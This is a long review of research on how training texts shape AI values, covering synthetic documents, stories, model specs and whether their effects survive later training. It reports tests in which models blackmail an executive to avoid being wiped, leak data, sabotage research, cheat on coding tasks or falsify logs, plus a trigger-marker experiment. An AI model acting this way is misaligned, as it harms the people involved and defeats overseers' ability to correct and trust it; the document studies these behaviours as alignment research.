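Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small related test in which they replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage of training. The model had learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on facts such as the person's country.

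In an informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026, naming a known fiction author as the source of a false claim lowered a model's belief in it considerably more than stating that the document was false. Having a credible expert deny the claim also worked, and the labels were about the same length. The experiment apparently used only one claim, though, and a reader pointed out that the model might simply have learned to disbelieve that claim. The experimenter then agreed that differences in phrasing explained much of the result. Any mention of athletics or medals seemed to matter, and it was hard to get general denials to work.

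That leaves very little evidence about fiction labels themselves. A useful follow-up would cover dozens of unrelated claims and compare labels that never mention a claim's subject, such as "from a novel", "from a newspaper" and a meaningless phrase of the same length. It would also test whether the model believes each claim with and without the label in the prompt, because a model might treat the claim as fiction only when it sees the label again.

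The biographies written by Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that a fictional style can weaken learning even without a label, at least when a more formal text contradicts it. But the disadvantage was modest and disappeared once novels were as consistent with the other biographies as newspapers were. Writing accurate information as a story may therefore reduce its credibility only slightly if nothing else in the training data contradicts it.

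## Stories, discussion and rule lists as ways to teach values

A story can influence a model even if the model doesn't take it as fact. A novel about an honest robot, for example, gives a model practice predicting what an AI would say and do. Web text includes a lot of writing about AI, some of it about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Some researchers suspect that models learn from this writing how AIs usually behave, and then behave that way themselves when a developer tells them they are AI assistants.

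Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that an AI's developers don't want. If the suspicion is right, developers could add training texts about AIs that behave well, but they would have to decide what kind.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got the text unchanged. For another, they replaced most documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, with other web text. Two more got the unchanged text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AIs made bad choices for one model and good choices for the other. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model picked the unwanted option.

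| Training text about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

The middle column covers 2,671 scenarios that also served as starting points for the synthetic documents. The last column covers 1,503 scenarios, based on a textbook, for which the researchers wrote no documents.

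Removing text about AI lowered the rate, which supports the hypothesis. Adding good examples lowered it much further. Bad examples had little effect, and none on the textbook scenarios. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the same order with smaller differences.

The good and bad examples came in the same forms: research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. The gap between 9% and 51% therefore comes from what the AIs in the documents did, and does not show which form works best.

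### Short scenario documents and long stories

In a separate experiment, Tice and colleagues compared three sets of documents that all showed good behaviour. They added each set to the midtraining data of a model whose other training text had few mentions of AI.

| Set | Amount | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario documents | About 500 million tokens | Short, dense texts about an AI facing a choice like those in the test |
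| Stories about a named being | 28,872 stories, 346 million tokens | A virtuous being whose name is a symbol new to the model, in many places and periods |
| Stories with a good AI | 5,219 texts, 881 million tokens | Old fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn |

The scenario documents worked much better than either set of stories. A model trained on them picked the unwanted option about 2% of the time on the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 31% for the filtered model trained without them.

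The stories about the named being had one modest success, which came when the prompt identified the model as that being. The model then made fewer unwanted choices than the one trained on unfiltered text. But filtering alone had already lowered the rate of unwanted choices from 45% to 31%, so this comparison may overstate the stories' effect.

When Tice and colleagues presented the work on a forum, a reader guessed that much of the scenario documents' advantage came from their similarity to the test questions. One of the researchers replied that the stories were more like novels than articles, and contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description per token of how the being should behave. By that estimate, 346 million tokens of stories contain about as much direct description as 17 million tokens of scenario documents.

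Both explanations could be right. The stories about the named being average about 12,000 tokens and the rewritten books about 169,000, so a lot of the training text was plot and scenery. They were also mostly about lower-stakes situations, and the good being was often a minor character. The result is weak evidence against stories as such, because almost everything else in the experiment varied along with the form, and the scenario documents also included some fiction.

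Tice and colleagues have released their scenario documents, which could provide a better test. Each matching scenario has an average of 2,815 documents about good choices, in several forms. A researcher could sort them by form, then train one model on the research papers, another on the science fiction, and so on. This wouldn't require pretraining new models, because in one of the team's experiments, a billion extra tokens at the end of training, half of them synthetic, lowered the rate of unwanted choices to about 1%.

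*Special Persona Training* also describes a team becoming less hopeful about fiction. The team generated 40,000 stories about the named being, each about 10,000 words long. They were set anywhere from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression and took forms such as folk tales and journal entries. Each story illustrated three principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, but some principles were hard to turn into plots. A story about preventing human extinction seems to need a villain who wants to cause it, so the text also has to describe the behaviour it is meant to discourage. The report concludes that dense, repetitive and direct text seems to work better than stories, though this conclusion rests on the same comparison.

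### Anthropic's stories

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. One of their tests puts a model in charge of a company's email. The model reads that the company is about to wipe it and that the man responsible is having an affair. It can then blackmail him or accept being wiped.

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that a model in this position treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as a fictional AI would. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits their idea that the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when a situation seems far from its safety training.

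They then tried to change how the model predicted fictional AIs would behave. They prompted a base model, which had no chat training yet, with the constitution and a sentence saying that a story by Claude would follow. The resulting stories were openly fictional and not about blackmail or the other tests. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories before ordinary chat training significantly reduced misbehaviour compared with chat training alone.

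The other model got no extra documents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the story form. Essays about well-behaved AIs might have worked just as well. The comparison does make it harder to argue that stories work only when they resemble the test.

For a later experiment, the researchers wrote about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which an AI models good mental health by setting boundaries, dealing with self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Many of the stories were about ordinary exchanges with users. Training on the stories together with the documents about the constitution reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with training on those documents alone.

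The extra text could explain some of this drop. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail kept falling as they enlarged their collection of constitution documents, up to 350 million tokens. But 30 million tokens would be a small addition to a collection of that size, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain a threefold drop. The stories also differed in content from the other documents, since they focused on psychological skills.

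The best mixture, a large set of constitution documents that emphasized positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture of over 300 million tokens, which included some stories, cut it from over 60% to 25%. The two mixtures differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in their results to the stories.

The argument for stories is that they can describe an AI's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions and speech. In a chat, an assistant might use one polite sentence to decline to blackmail someone. In a story, the narrator can also report that the AI noticed the opportunity, was tempted, and decided that its own survival didn't justify the harm. Kutasov and colleagues wanted the model to learn this way of deciding and the emotional habits that go with it. They admit that they don't know which features of the stories matter. Any collection of stories about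 kind and ethical AIs might work just as well, with or without the thoughts and feelings.

### What a narrator can teach

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests part of this argument with much better control over content. For each story, one model wrote a conversation in which a helper gives someone advice, and another model added the narration, so the researchers could change what the narrator said while keeping the conversation fixed.

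Some conversations were about spreadsheets and others about comforting someone through a loss or an illness. The narration hinted that the helper enjoyed spreadsheets and disliked giving comfort in one version of the stories, and the opposite in another. The hints came only through posture, movement and metaphor. In one story, a colleague mentions a spreadsheet function and the helper's fingers pause over the keys, as if the air had thickened, before the helper gives a correct answer. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers discarded any that stated a preference outright.

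Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on 4,000 stories of one kind, then asked it in ordinary chats to choose between two tasks.

| Narration in the training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
|---|---|---|
| No training on stories | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

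The narration changed the model's choices by 50 percentage points, although no character stated the preference. The last column covers kinds of task that didn't appear in the stories, so what the model learned extended beyond spreadsheets.

This is good evidence that narration can convey a trait that dialogue doesn't. It doesn't show that stories work better than essays, because every version was a story and only the narrated content varied. The researchers also trained the model in a chat format, in which a user asked for a story and the assistant wrote it. In a related experiment, they trained a base model on stories as plain documents, and its behaviour changed in a similar way. The effect was substantially weaker when they mixed in other text to imitate pretraining.

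#### Bad examples in a good collection

Stories can also teach unwanted traits. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 6,000 stories about helpful people giving advice. In 100 of these, someone insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training on the stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training only on the stories without harmful advice, the rates were 0.9% and 0%.

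A developer who generates thousands of stories would therefore want to check for rare bad scenes as well as average quality. Someone who read 20 randomly chosen stories from this collection would have only about a 28% chance of finding one with sabotage.

#### Characters who resemble the assistant

The helpers in these stories were human, which is a problem for the simplest form of the hypothesis, that a model learns how to behave from texts about AI. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect than stories about people.

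A character's manner affected whether the model adopted its habits. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half with polite, helpful characters and half with dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful characters began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the two topics to make sure that neither was easier to learn. In later chats, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a prompt told the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

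According to the researchers, the model learns to connect an internal state with the text that comes next. Reading about a helpful character who has just heard "don't" puts the model in a certain state, and the next sentence is about bees. If a chat with a user puts the model in a similar state, it will tend to continue in the same way. That state depends on both whether the text is a story or a chat and how the speaker has behaved so far.

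This suggests another possible reason why the long stories that Tice and colleagues tested did poorly. An angelic being in Elizabethan England may not resemble an AI assistant closely enough, however well it behaves. The influence estimates described earlier are consistent with this explanation, since one of the most influential passages for a reply about shutdown was about a man dying of thirst.

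The most tightly controlled of these experiments changed only the name of a university. The researchers wrote stories in which a character defends a moral position while wearing a university sweatshirt or drinking from a university cup, then filled in the university's name afterwards. When characters from universities such as Yale argued for putting future generations first and characters from less famous ones argued for people alive today, 54.8% of GPT-4.1's later answers favoured future generations. When the two groups of characters swapped positions, 21.1% did.

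These stories set two groups of speakers against each other, whereas the documents with famous names in the previous section all agreed. The result therefore fits the suggestion that a source's reputation matters mainly when sources conflict. But the explanation may be resemblance rather than trust. The model also picked up a habit of comparing things to otters or octopuses more than twice as often from characters linked to elite universities, and such comparisons contain no claim to believe.

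### Reasons behind the examples

Some developers call a document like Anthropic's constitution a model spec. They usually teach it through example conversations, but the same examples can fit more than one principle. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tried to resolve this ambiguity in advance by training models on documents that discuss the spec.

The researchers demonstrated the method with chats in which the assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable food or because they like American things. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then trained both on the same chats.

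The copies generalized differently from the chats. The first copy's answers favored affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second's were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the same tendencies less strongly. Both sets contained the same kind of document with different content, so the experiment tests the effect of stated reasons.

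Li, Wichers and colleagues then tried the method on a scenario much like Anthropic's. In it, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec for this test explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm acceptance.

| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5 32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3 32B |
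|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor example chats | 68% | 54% |
| Example chats that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example chats | 5% | 7% |

The example chats were simple one-question conversations, so the models had to apply what they learned to a much longer task with tools. Neither the documents alone nor the chats alone came close to this result. But the documents also added more training text, and the researchers didn't compare them with the same content in another form.

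The advantage also depends on how many example chats a developer has. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many chats with reasoning to do as well as it did without them. As the number of chats grew towards 80,000, models trained with and without the documents both approached zero misbehaviour, so the test was too easy to show a difference between them. The documents might still help in harder situations, or heavy training on reasoning might make them unnecessary.

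In a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the Qwen models had chat training before they were trained on the documents. The cheese experiment used the team's recommended order, with the documents before any chat training. A reader argued that this order is safer because a model that already has an identity might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see.

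### Bare rules, more rules and explained rules

A spec can consist mainly of rules or explain the values behind them. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared three specs built around the same five rules. The first stated little beyond the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many narrower rules and was as long as the second. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

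Both longer specs led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules. The two differed more clearly on "policy misuse", where a model reinterprets one of its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. For instance, a model might cite a rule about protecting the company as its reason for leaking a manager's private messages.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
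| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two longer specs, because documents based on the bare rules had less material and probably repeated themselves more. On Qwen2.5, the spec with reasons did much better than the one with subrules. On Qwen3, policy misuse was already rare, so there was little room for a difference.

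The models in this experiment trained on varied documents that discussed the rules, not on the rule lists themselves. Others have used the same method, including Baines and colleagues for their charter about trading ships. The experiment varied the content of the spec but not the form of the documents, so the results provide little evidence about how a bare list of rules on a web page would affect a model.

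Kutasov and colleagues came closer to comparing forms. They wrote several kinds of document about the constitution, and two taught it best. One imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The other discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Both did better than documents that described Claude, or AIs in general, as acting in line with it. The researchers think that discussion lets a model explore the details, whereas a prescriptive text doesn't. But content varied here too, because a discussion of the constitution contains different information from a description of Claude's conduct.

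Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes finetuning Gemini 3 Flash on documents in which Gemini shows desired traits. The team first had another model write documents for each trait from a short bulleted list, but these forced the traits into situations where they didn't fit. A longer description that also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them worked best, though the team also made other improvements and didn't test this one separately.

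They suggest that when every document presents a situation that calls for a trait and then shows the trait, the model can lower its loss by learning to show the trait all the time. In a related case, they tried to use example chats to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests, and it began doing so even for "What is 1+1?". A list of traits makes this mistake easy because it doesn't prompt the model writing the documents to include situations where the trait would be out of place.

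Many of the team's early documents had a character who criticises Gemini, then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The researchers suspect that this plot muddled the training signal, since half of each document was criticism of the behaviour they wanted to teach.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared training on documents with training on questions and answers. They chose compassion for animals as the value to teach partly because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new text easier to see.

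The documents resembled reports from institutions. They claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other creatures, and that considering welfare leads to better results in many fields. They never told the reader to care about animals. In the question-and-answer set, a user asked about an animal and an assistant replied compassionately.

The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one on each set, and tested them on 26 questions about subjects such as farming and wildlife management. A language model graded each answer on whichever of 13 criteria applied, such as whether the answer offered less harmful alternatives or acknowledged that animals can feel pain. To see how long the effects lasted, the researchers then trained both copies on ordinary chats unrelated to animals.

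| Unrelated chat examples seen afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead shrank from 36 points to 6, and then to half a point, which was not statistically significant. Commercial post-training uses far more than 5,000 examples, but a developer could also use far more than 3,000 documents.

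The initial gap doesn't isolate the effect of form, because the documents and the questions and answers also differed in the amount of text trained on and the claims they made. The documents contributed 5.12 million tokens to the loss, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million from the questions and answers, since the replies were short and the researchers masked the user's words. Only the documents described compassion as something that helpful AIs naturally have.

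It is also odd that the question-and-answer model later improved by 11 points while training on chats unrelated to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this is related to the structure of the two sets of chats. Length could be the reason. Their compassionate replies averaged only 74 tokens, and a model that has learned to answer in a few sentences has little room to mention everything on the marking list. Longer replies would then raise its score without making it more compassionate. Grading answers of equal length would test this.

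Models trained on documents about animal welfare scored 55.7%, and models trained on similarly produced documents about urban density scored 44.8%. Because the two sets of documents had the same form, this 11-point difference is a better estimate of what the animal content contributed than the 36-point gap.

The researchers also wrote two sets of 5,400 documents about animal welfare. One set attributed compassion to AI systems, and the other never mentioned AI. The model trained on the AI version became noticeably more compassionate, which supports the idea that models learn how to behave from text about AIs. In *Story Imprinting*, however, stories about people were enough to change a model's behavior. Stories may not need to mention AIs because they can show a person doing the assistant's job, whereas a report that makes a general claim may need to say that the claim is about AIs before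 it affects an assistant.

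## Demonstrations, descriptions and what survives later training

The animal-welfare documents in the previous section lost nearly all of their lead during later chat training, so developers need to consider whether early gains will last. They also have to decide how much of the wanted behaviour to demonstrate rather than describe. Each demonstration covers one situation, but a description of a rule can cover situations that nobody has thought of yet.

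### Two reasons for choosing the same crew

Baines and colleagues designed their ship-trading task to test both of these things. A model plays a clerk who assigns trading runs to crews. It could do this by following a charter, under which a crew qualifies for a run if its skill matches the difficulty, it has made fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. Among qualified crews, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry rank. The charter never mentions money. The clerk could instead maximise profit by always picking the crew with the lowest total quote:

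quote = mobilisation fee + daily rate × sailors × days + supplements

In one published example, Kest is the only crew with enough skill for a run. It is also the cheapest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next cheapest crew. Choosing Kest both follows the charter and saves money, so a model trained on this example could be learning to do either.

The researchers midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Control models got only ordinary text. After general chat training, the researchers trained every model on 8,192 assignments. In the basic version, both motives led to the same choice in every assignment. In another version, 164 of the assignments (2%) showed a choice consistent with only one motive. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different choices.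 These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of documents.

| Documents | Assignments in fine-tuning | Chose the charter's crew | Chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| None | All ambiguous | 37% | 55% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 5% | 92% |
| Charter | 164 favour profit | 13% | 82% |
| None | 164 favour profit | 5% | 92% |
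| Profit | 164 favour the charter | 38% | 46% |
| None | 164 favour the charter | 77% | 9% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined the model's motive. Changing 164 examples cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, only eight points above the control. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised that rate only to 17%. The influence of the profit documents survived better, and the model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time after contrary examples, compared with 9% for the control. This was the only strong resistance to contrary examples the researchers found among the main runs.

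The pattern was similar in two smaller Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, but documents had no effect on one with 4 billion. Nearly every one of these results comes from a single training run.

The fine-tuning data may partly explain the collapse, because profit accounts for all 8,192 assignments and following the charter accounts for only 8,028. Those 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they don't train the model to favour the charter, and nothing in the data counteracts the 164 that fit only profit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the documents also lost most of their benefit in another experiment, where 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit.

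The control models allow a comparison of demonstrations with descriptions. Without any charter documents, 164 examples that favoured the charter produced 77% charter-following in GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 90% for documents followed by ambiguous examples. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the examples produced more charter-following than 190 million tokens of documents (85% against 75%). In the 12-billion-parameter model, the examples and 50 million tokens of documents both produced 65%. The examples had the advantage of being in the same form as the test, but each example's answer was typically just a line naming the crew.

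Baines and colleagues tried to restore the 27-billion-parameter model's adherence to the charter by telling it to act as a dispatcher, or by naming the charter and telling the model to follow it. Neither reminder led to a significant improvement. Only putting the full rules in the prompt helped.

How much this should worry developers depends on their own data. A large post-training set probably contains examples that conflict with the developer's intentions, but they would be spread over many subjects. In the ship experiment, every contrary example was an instance of the tested task.

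### Rules that appear only in documents

Seven of the charter's rules can decide between crews, but the fine-tuning examples covered only five. The other two, the weekly limit and the deferral tie-break, appeared only in the documents. Midtraining raised compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The models therefore learned something about these rules from the documents, but didn't follow them reliably.

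About half of the charter documents contained worked cases. One memo, for example, listed four crews tied on the first two measures, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 deferrals, and explained why the run went to the crew with 4. The other documents described the practice in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two withheld rules with the same amount of description, the gain on those rules shrank.

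They also replaced the worked cases for every rule with descriptions, then tested the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on rules that the fine-tuning examples did cover. The usual documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while descriptions alone raised it only to 37%, a gain about two thirds smaller. The gap between showing and describing may be wider than this, because the published sample of a purely descriptive memo still includes a short comparison of two named crews.

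In a separate experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line in two semicolons and writing AND and OR in capitals. The documents covered all eight rules, but the fine-tuning examples were programs that used only four. The table shows how often models followed the rules when answering questions that tested those rules.

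| Model | Rules shown in examples, before → after fine-tuning | Withheld rules, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% → 83% | 48% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 88% | 60% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% → 91% | 75% → 50% |

The models learned the withheld rules from the documents but used them less after about 1,000 examples. The examples neither used nor broke those rules. Perhaps the models learned from them that Python 4 is ordinary Python with only four changes. If so, a developer who demonstrates only part of a model spec could make the model less likely to follow the rest.

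Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, had a different effect. The researchers added the parameter changes from midtraining to Google's finished Gemma 4 31B, which could reason before answering. After 512 examples, they had it write Python 4 programs, run them and learn from the results. Use of the demonstrated rules rose to over 70%. Use of the withheld rules also rose, but levelled off at around 20%. The model solved nearly all the problems meant for those rules by other means, such as multiplying matrices without the new operator. The reward was for working programs, so it did little to favour the withheld rules over these alternatives.

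### Whether documents change what examples teach

The ambiguous ship assignments resemble the cheese chats of Li, Wichers and colleagues, who found that documents about a model spec changed how models generalised from the same examples. Baines and colleagues repeated that experiment with six models. They pointed out that documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American with or without the cheese chats. To separate this from a change in what the chats teach, they calculated

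interaction = T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly the model shows the trait. Suppose that T is 20% with neither, 30% with examples, 40% with documents and 50% with both. The interaction is 50 − 30 − 40 + 20 = 0, so the two effects simply add up. If T were 65% with both, the interaction would be 15 points, and the documents would have made the examples more effective.

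Across six models and two traits, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest pro-American interaction but no clear interaction for affordability. The original result came from a Llama model, so it seems real but may not carry over to other models.

Baines and colleagues had more success reproducing the email-agent results. Qwen2.5 32B misbehaved 6% of the time after training on documents and good example chats. When they reversed the replies in 2% of the chats, misbehaviour rose to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. With 20% reversed, the documents no longer kept misbehaviour below the level of the original model. Documents gave more protection here than in the ship task, possibly because the spec explained the reasons for its rules or because the chats were much less like the test.

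### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' scenario documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs made good choices, and another on the same number in which AIs made bad choices. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

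On multiple-choice questions similar to the scenarios in the documents, models trained on good examples again did best and those trained on bad examples did worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The gaps were smaller still on textbook questions.

The order did not hold on seven tests of chat behaviour, covering topics such as deception, harmful advice and compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. Good and bad examples led to similar scores on five of them. Good examples led to better scores on a blackmail scenario, and bad examples did so on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Oddly, both copies scored at least as well on all seven tests as the copy with no documents.

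OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which may help it learn good behaviour during later training. If that is right, a document's subject matters more than whether the AI in it behaves well. That would weaken the case that models copy the AIs they read about, although the multiple-choice results still support this idea in situations similar to those in the documents.

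The third group of tests gave the model tasks, including coding problems it could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The copy with good examples was the best at not colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but the worst on a test that involved checking long documents.

Further reinforcement learning improved scores on every chat test except blackmail, although none of that training was about safety. OpenAI used one collection of documents and added it only after pretraining. It notes that using other kinds of documents, using more of them or adding them earlier might work better. It didn't check whether the documents had made the model better at noticing that it was being tested.

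### What a good demonstration contains

The results so far seem to favour demonstrations over descriptions, but Kutasov and colleagues found that showing a model the right action can change its behaviour surprisingly little. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, then trained it on different sets of chats.

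| Chat training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Assistant declines to misbehave in similar situations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Same, with ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More chats with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

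The assistant in the second row made the right choice in all of the roughly 10,000 chats, but training on them reduced misbehaviour by only seven points. To get better replies, the researchers generated them with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and stay within established rules, which they removed before training. In a published reply generated without the instruction, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system but mostly discusses ship repairs. In one generated with it, another assistant works through its duty not to falsify records before deciding what to do. "Reasoning" here means an explanation in the reply itself, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking stage.

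In the advice chats, the user faces the dilemma. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act with less human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests ways to respond faster, but leaves the decision to the people responsible. These chats are quite unlike a test in which an AI reads a company's email and finds material for blackmail, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of chats that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice chats also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

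The advice format alone can't explain this. In the last step of making the chats, Claude rewrote each reply to agree more closely with the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the reasons in the replies and how well they matched the constitution apparently made the difference. The best demonstrations in this study therefore contained a good deal of description, because the assistant explained its principles as it applied them. The ship assignments had no such explanations. Baines and colleagues did try adding short phrases about the charter to the answers, which had little effect, but these were stock phrases that gave no reasons.

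### Effects that lasted

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether gains from training on documents survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small, Haiku-class Anthropic model. One was trained only on general chats, with a little safety data. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution, then on the same general chats, chats focused on avoiding harm, or chats about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

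The documents and the high-quality chats improved results on tests of misbehaviour and knowledge of the constitution, and on a lighter version of the automated assessment. These gains persisted through reinforcement learning. The researchers report that the two kinds of training reinforced each other and produced a better final model. However, reinforcement learning helped models recall facts about the constitution without raising their scores on open-ended questions about values.

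Tice and colleagues likewise found that the effects of their documents persisted through chat training and preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs behave badly only when a special marker is present. They then trained it on 200,000 ordinary chats before training it to give dangerous advice with the marker in the prompt. When they removed the marker, the model gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents.

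The marker had evidently kept its meaning through the ordinary chats. But the method didn't work reliably in related models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. It also prevented dangerous advice less effectively than the simpler method of openly telling the model during training that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice.

### Gemini's difficult midtraining

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on its trait documents, on chats in which the assistant shows the same traits, or on both. Four tests placed the model in situations unlike the training chats. In one, it played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. In another, an auditor spent five turns trying to make it violate a trait.

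The chats helped on all four tests, with effects from mild to significant. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chats. The documents were much better than chats alone at teaching the model to name the traits when asked for important values. In the team's early attempts, models could name the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, so a developer who checked only what a model says about its values might have stopped training too soon.

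For many weeks, the team could not get good results from midtraining, which often severely damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a model without chat training seemed to help, because it had no chat skills to lose. Damage can also look like good behaviour. A model that has forgotten how to use tools may pass a test of restraint only because it can't misuse them.

Chats had the drawback of teaching conversational habits along with the traits. After training on chats that often opened by validating the user's feelings, the model opened 26% of its replies that way. When the team filtered out those chats, the share fell to 20%, with no clear change in how often the model confirmed delusions. The team suggests that documents can convey the traits with fewer of these habits.

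### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baines and colleagues | An invented charter, half with worked cases | Ambiguous examples, or 2% contrary ones | Strong effect, mostly lost with contrary examples |
| OpenAI | Invented AIs facing a choice | Reasoning and coding, no safety training | Consistent only on questions like the documents |
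| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories | Training for harmless behaviour | Gains persisted |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing chosen traits | Chats showing the same traits | Gains on most tests |

The amount of text doesn't explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, since Anthropic's larger collections were also a little over 300 million tokens. The later training seems more important. Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed the documents with training towards the same goals. OpenAI's later training was about other subjects, and some of the training in the ship task directly opposed the documents. The gains lasted where later training supported them. That is less impressive than gains surviving opposing training, but a careful developer would try to arrange such support.

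Content may matter too. Anthropic's documents explained the principles of the model being trained, whereas OpenAI's described fictional AIs in situations like those of one test. The tests also differed. Anthropic mainly tested for blackmail, one of the few areas where OpenAI found a clear benefit from good examples, so the two companies' results agree fairly well on the most similar test.

OpenAI tested a model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly, a useful control that Anthropic's comparison lacked. In OpenAI's chat tests, that model also beat the one with no documents. Some of Anthropic's gain could likewise come from training on any text about AI and ethics. Anthropic could check this by repeating its reinforcement learning with equally long documents about a constitution that supports different values.

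### Documents that a model might recognise as planted

All of these methods add machine-written documents to a model's training data. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post whose author calls it speculative, argues that this could become dangerous as models grow more capable. Language models are good at inferring a text's origin. Planted stories and articles about well-behaved AIs have a recognisable style, and nothing else in the training data refers to them. A model with detailed information about its own situation might infer that its developers had invented part of what it had learned about the world.

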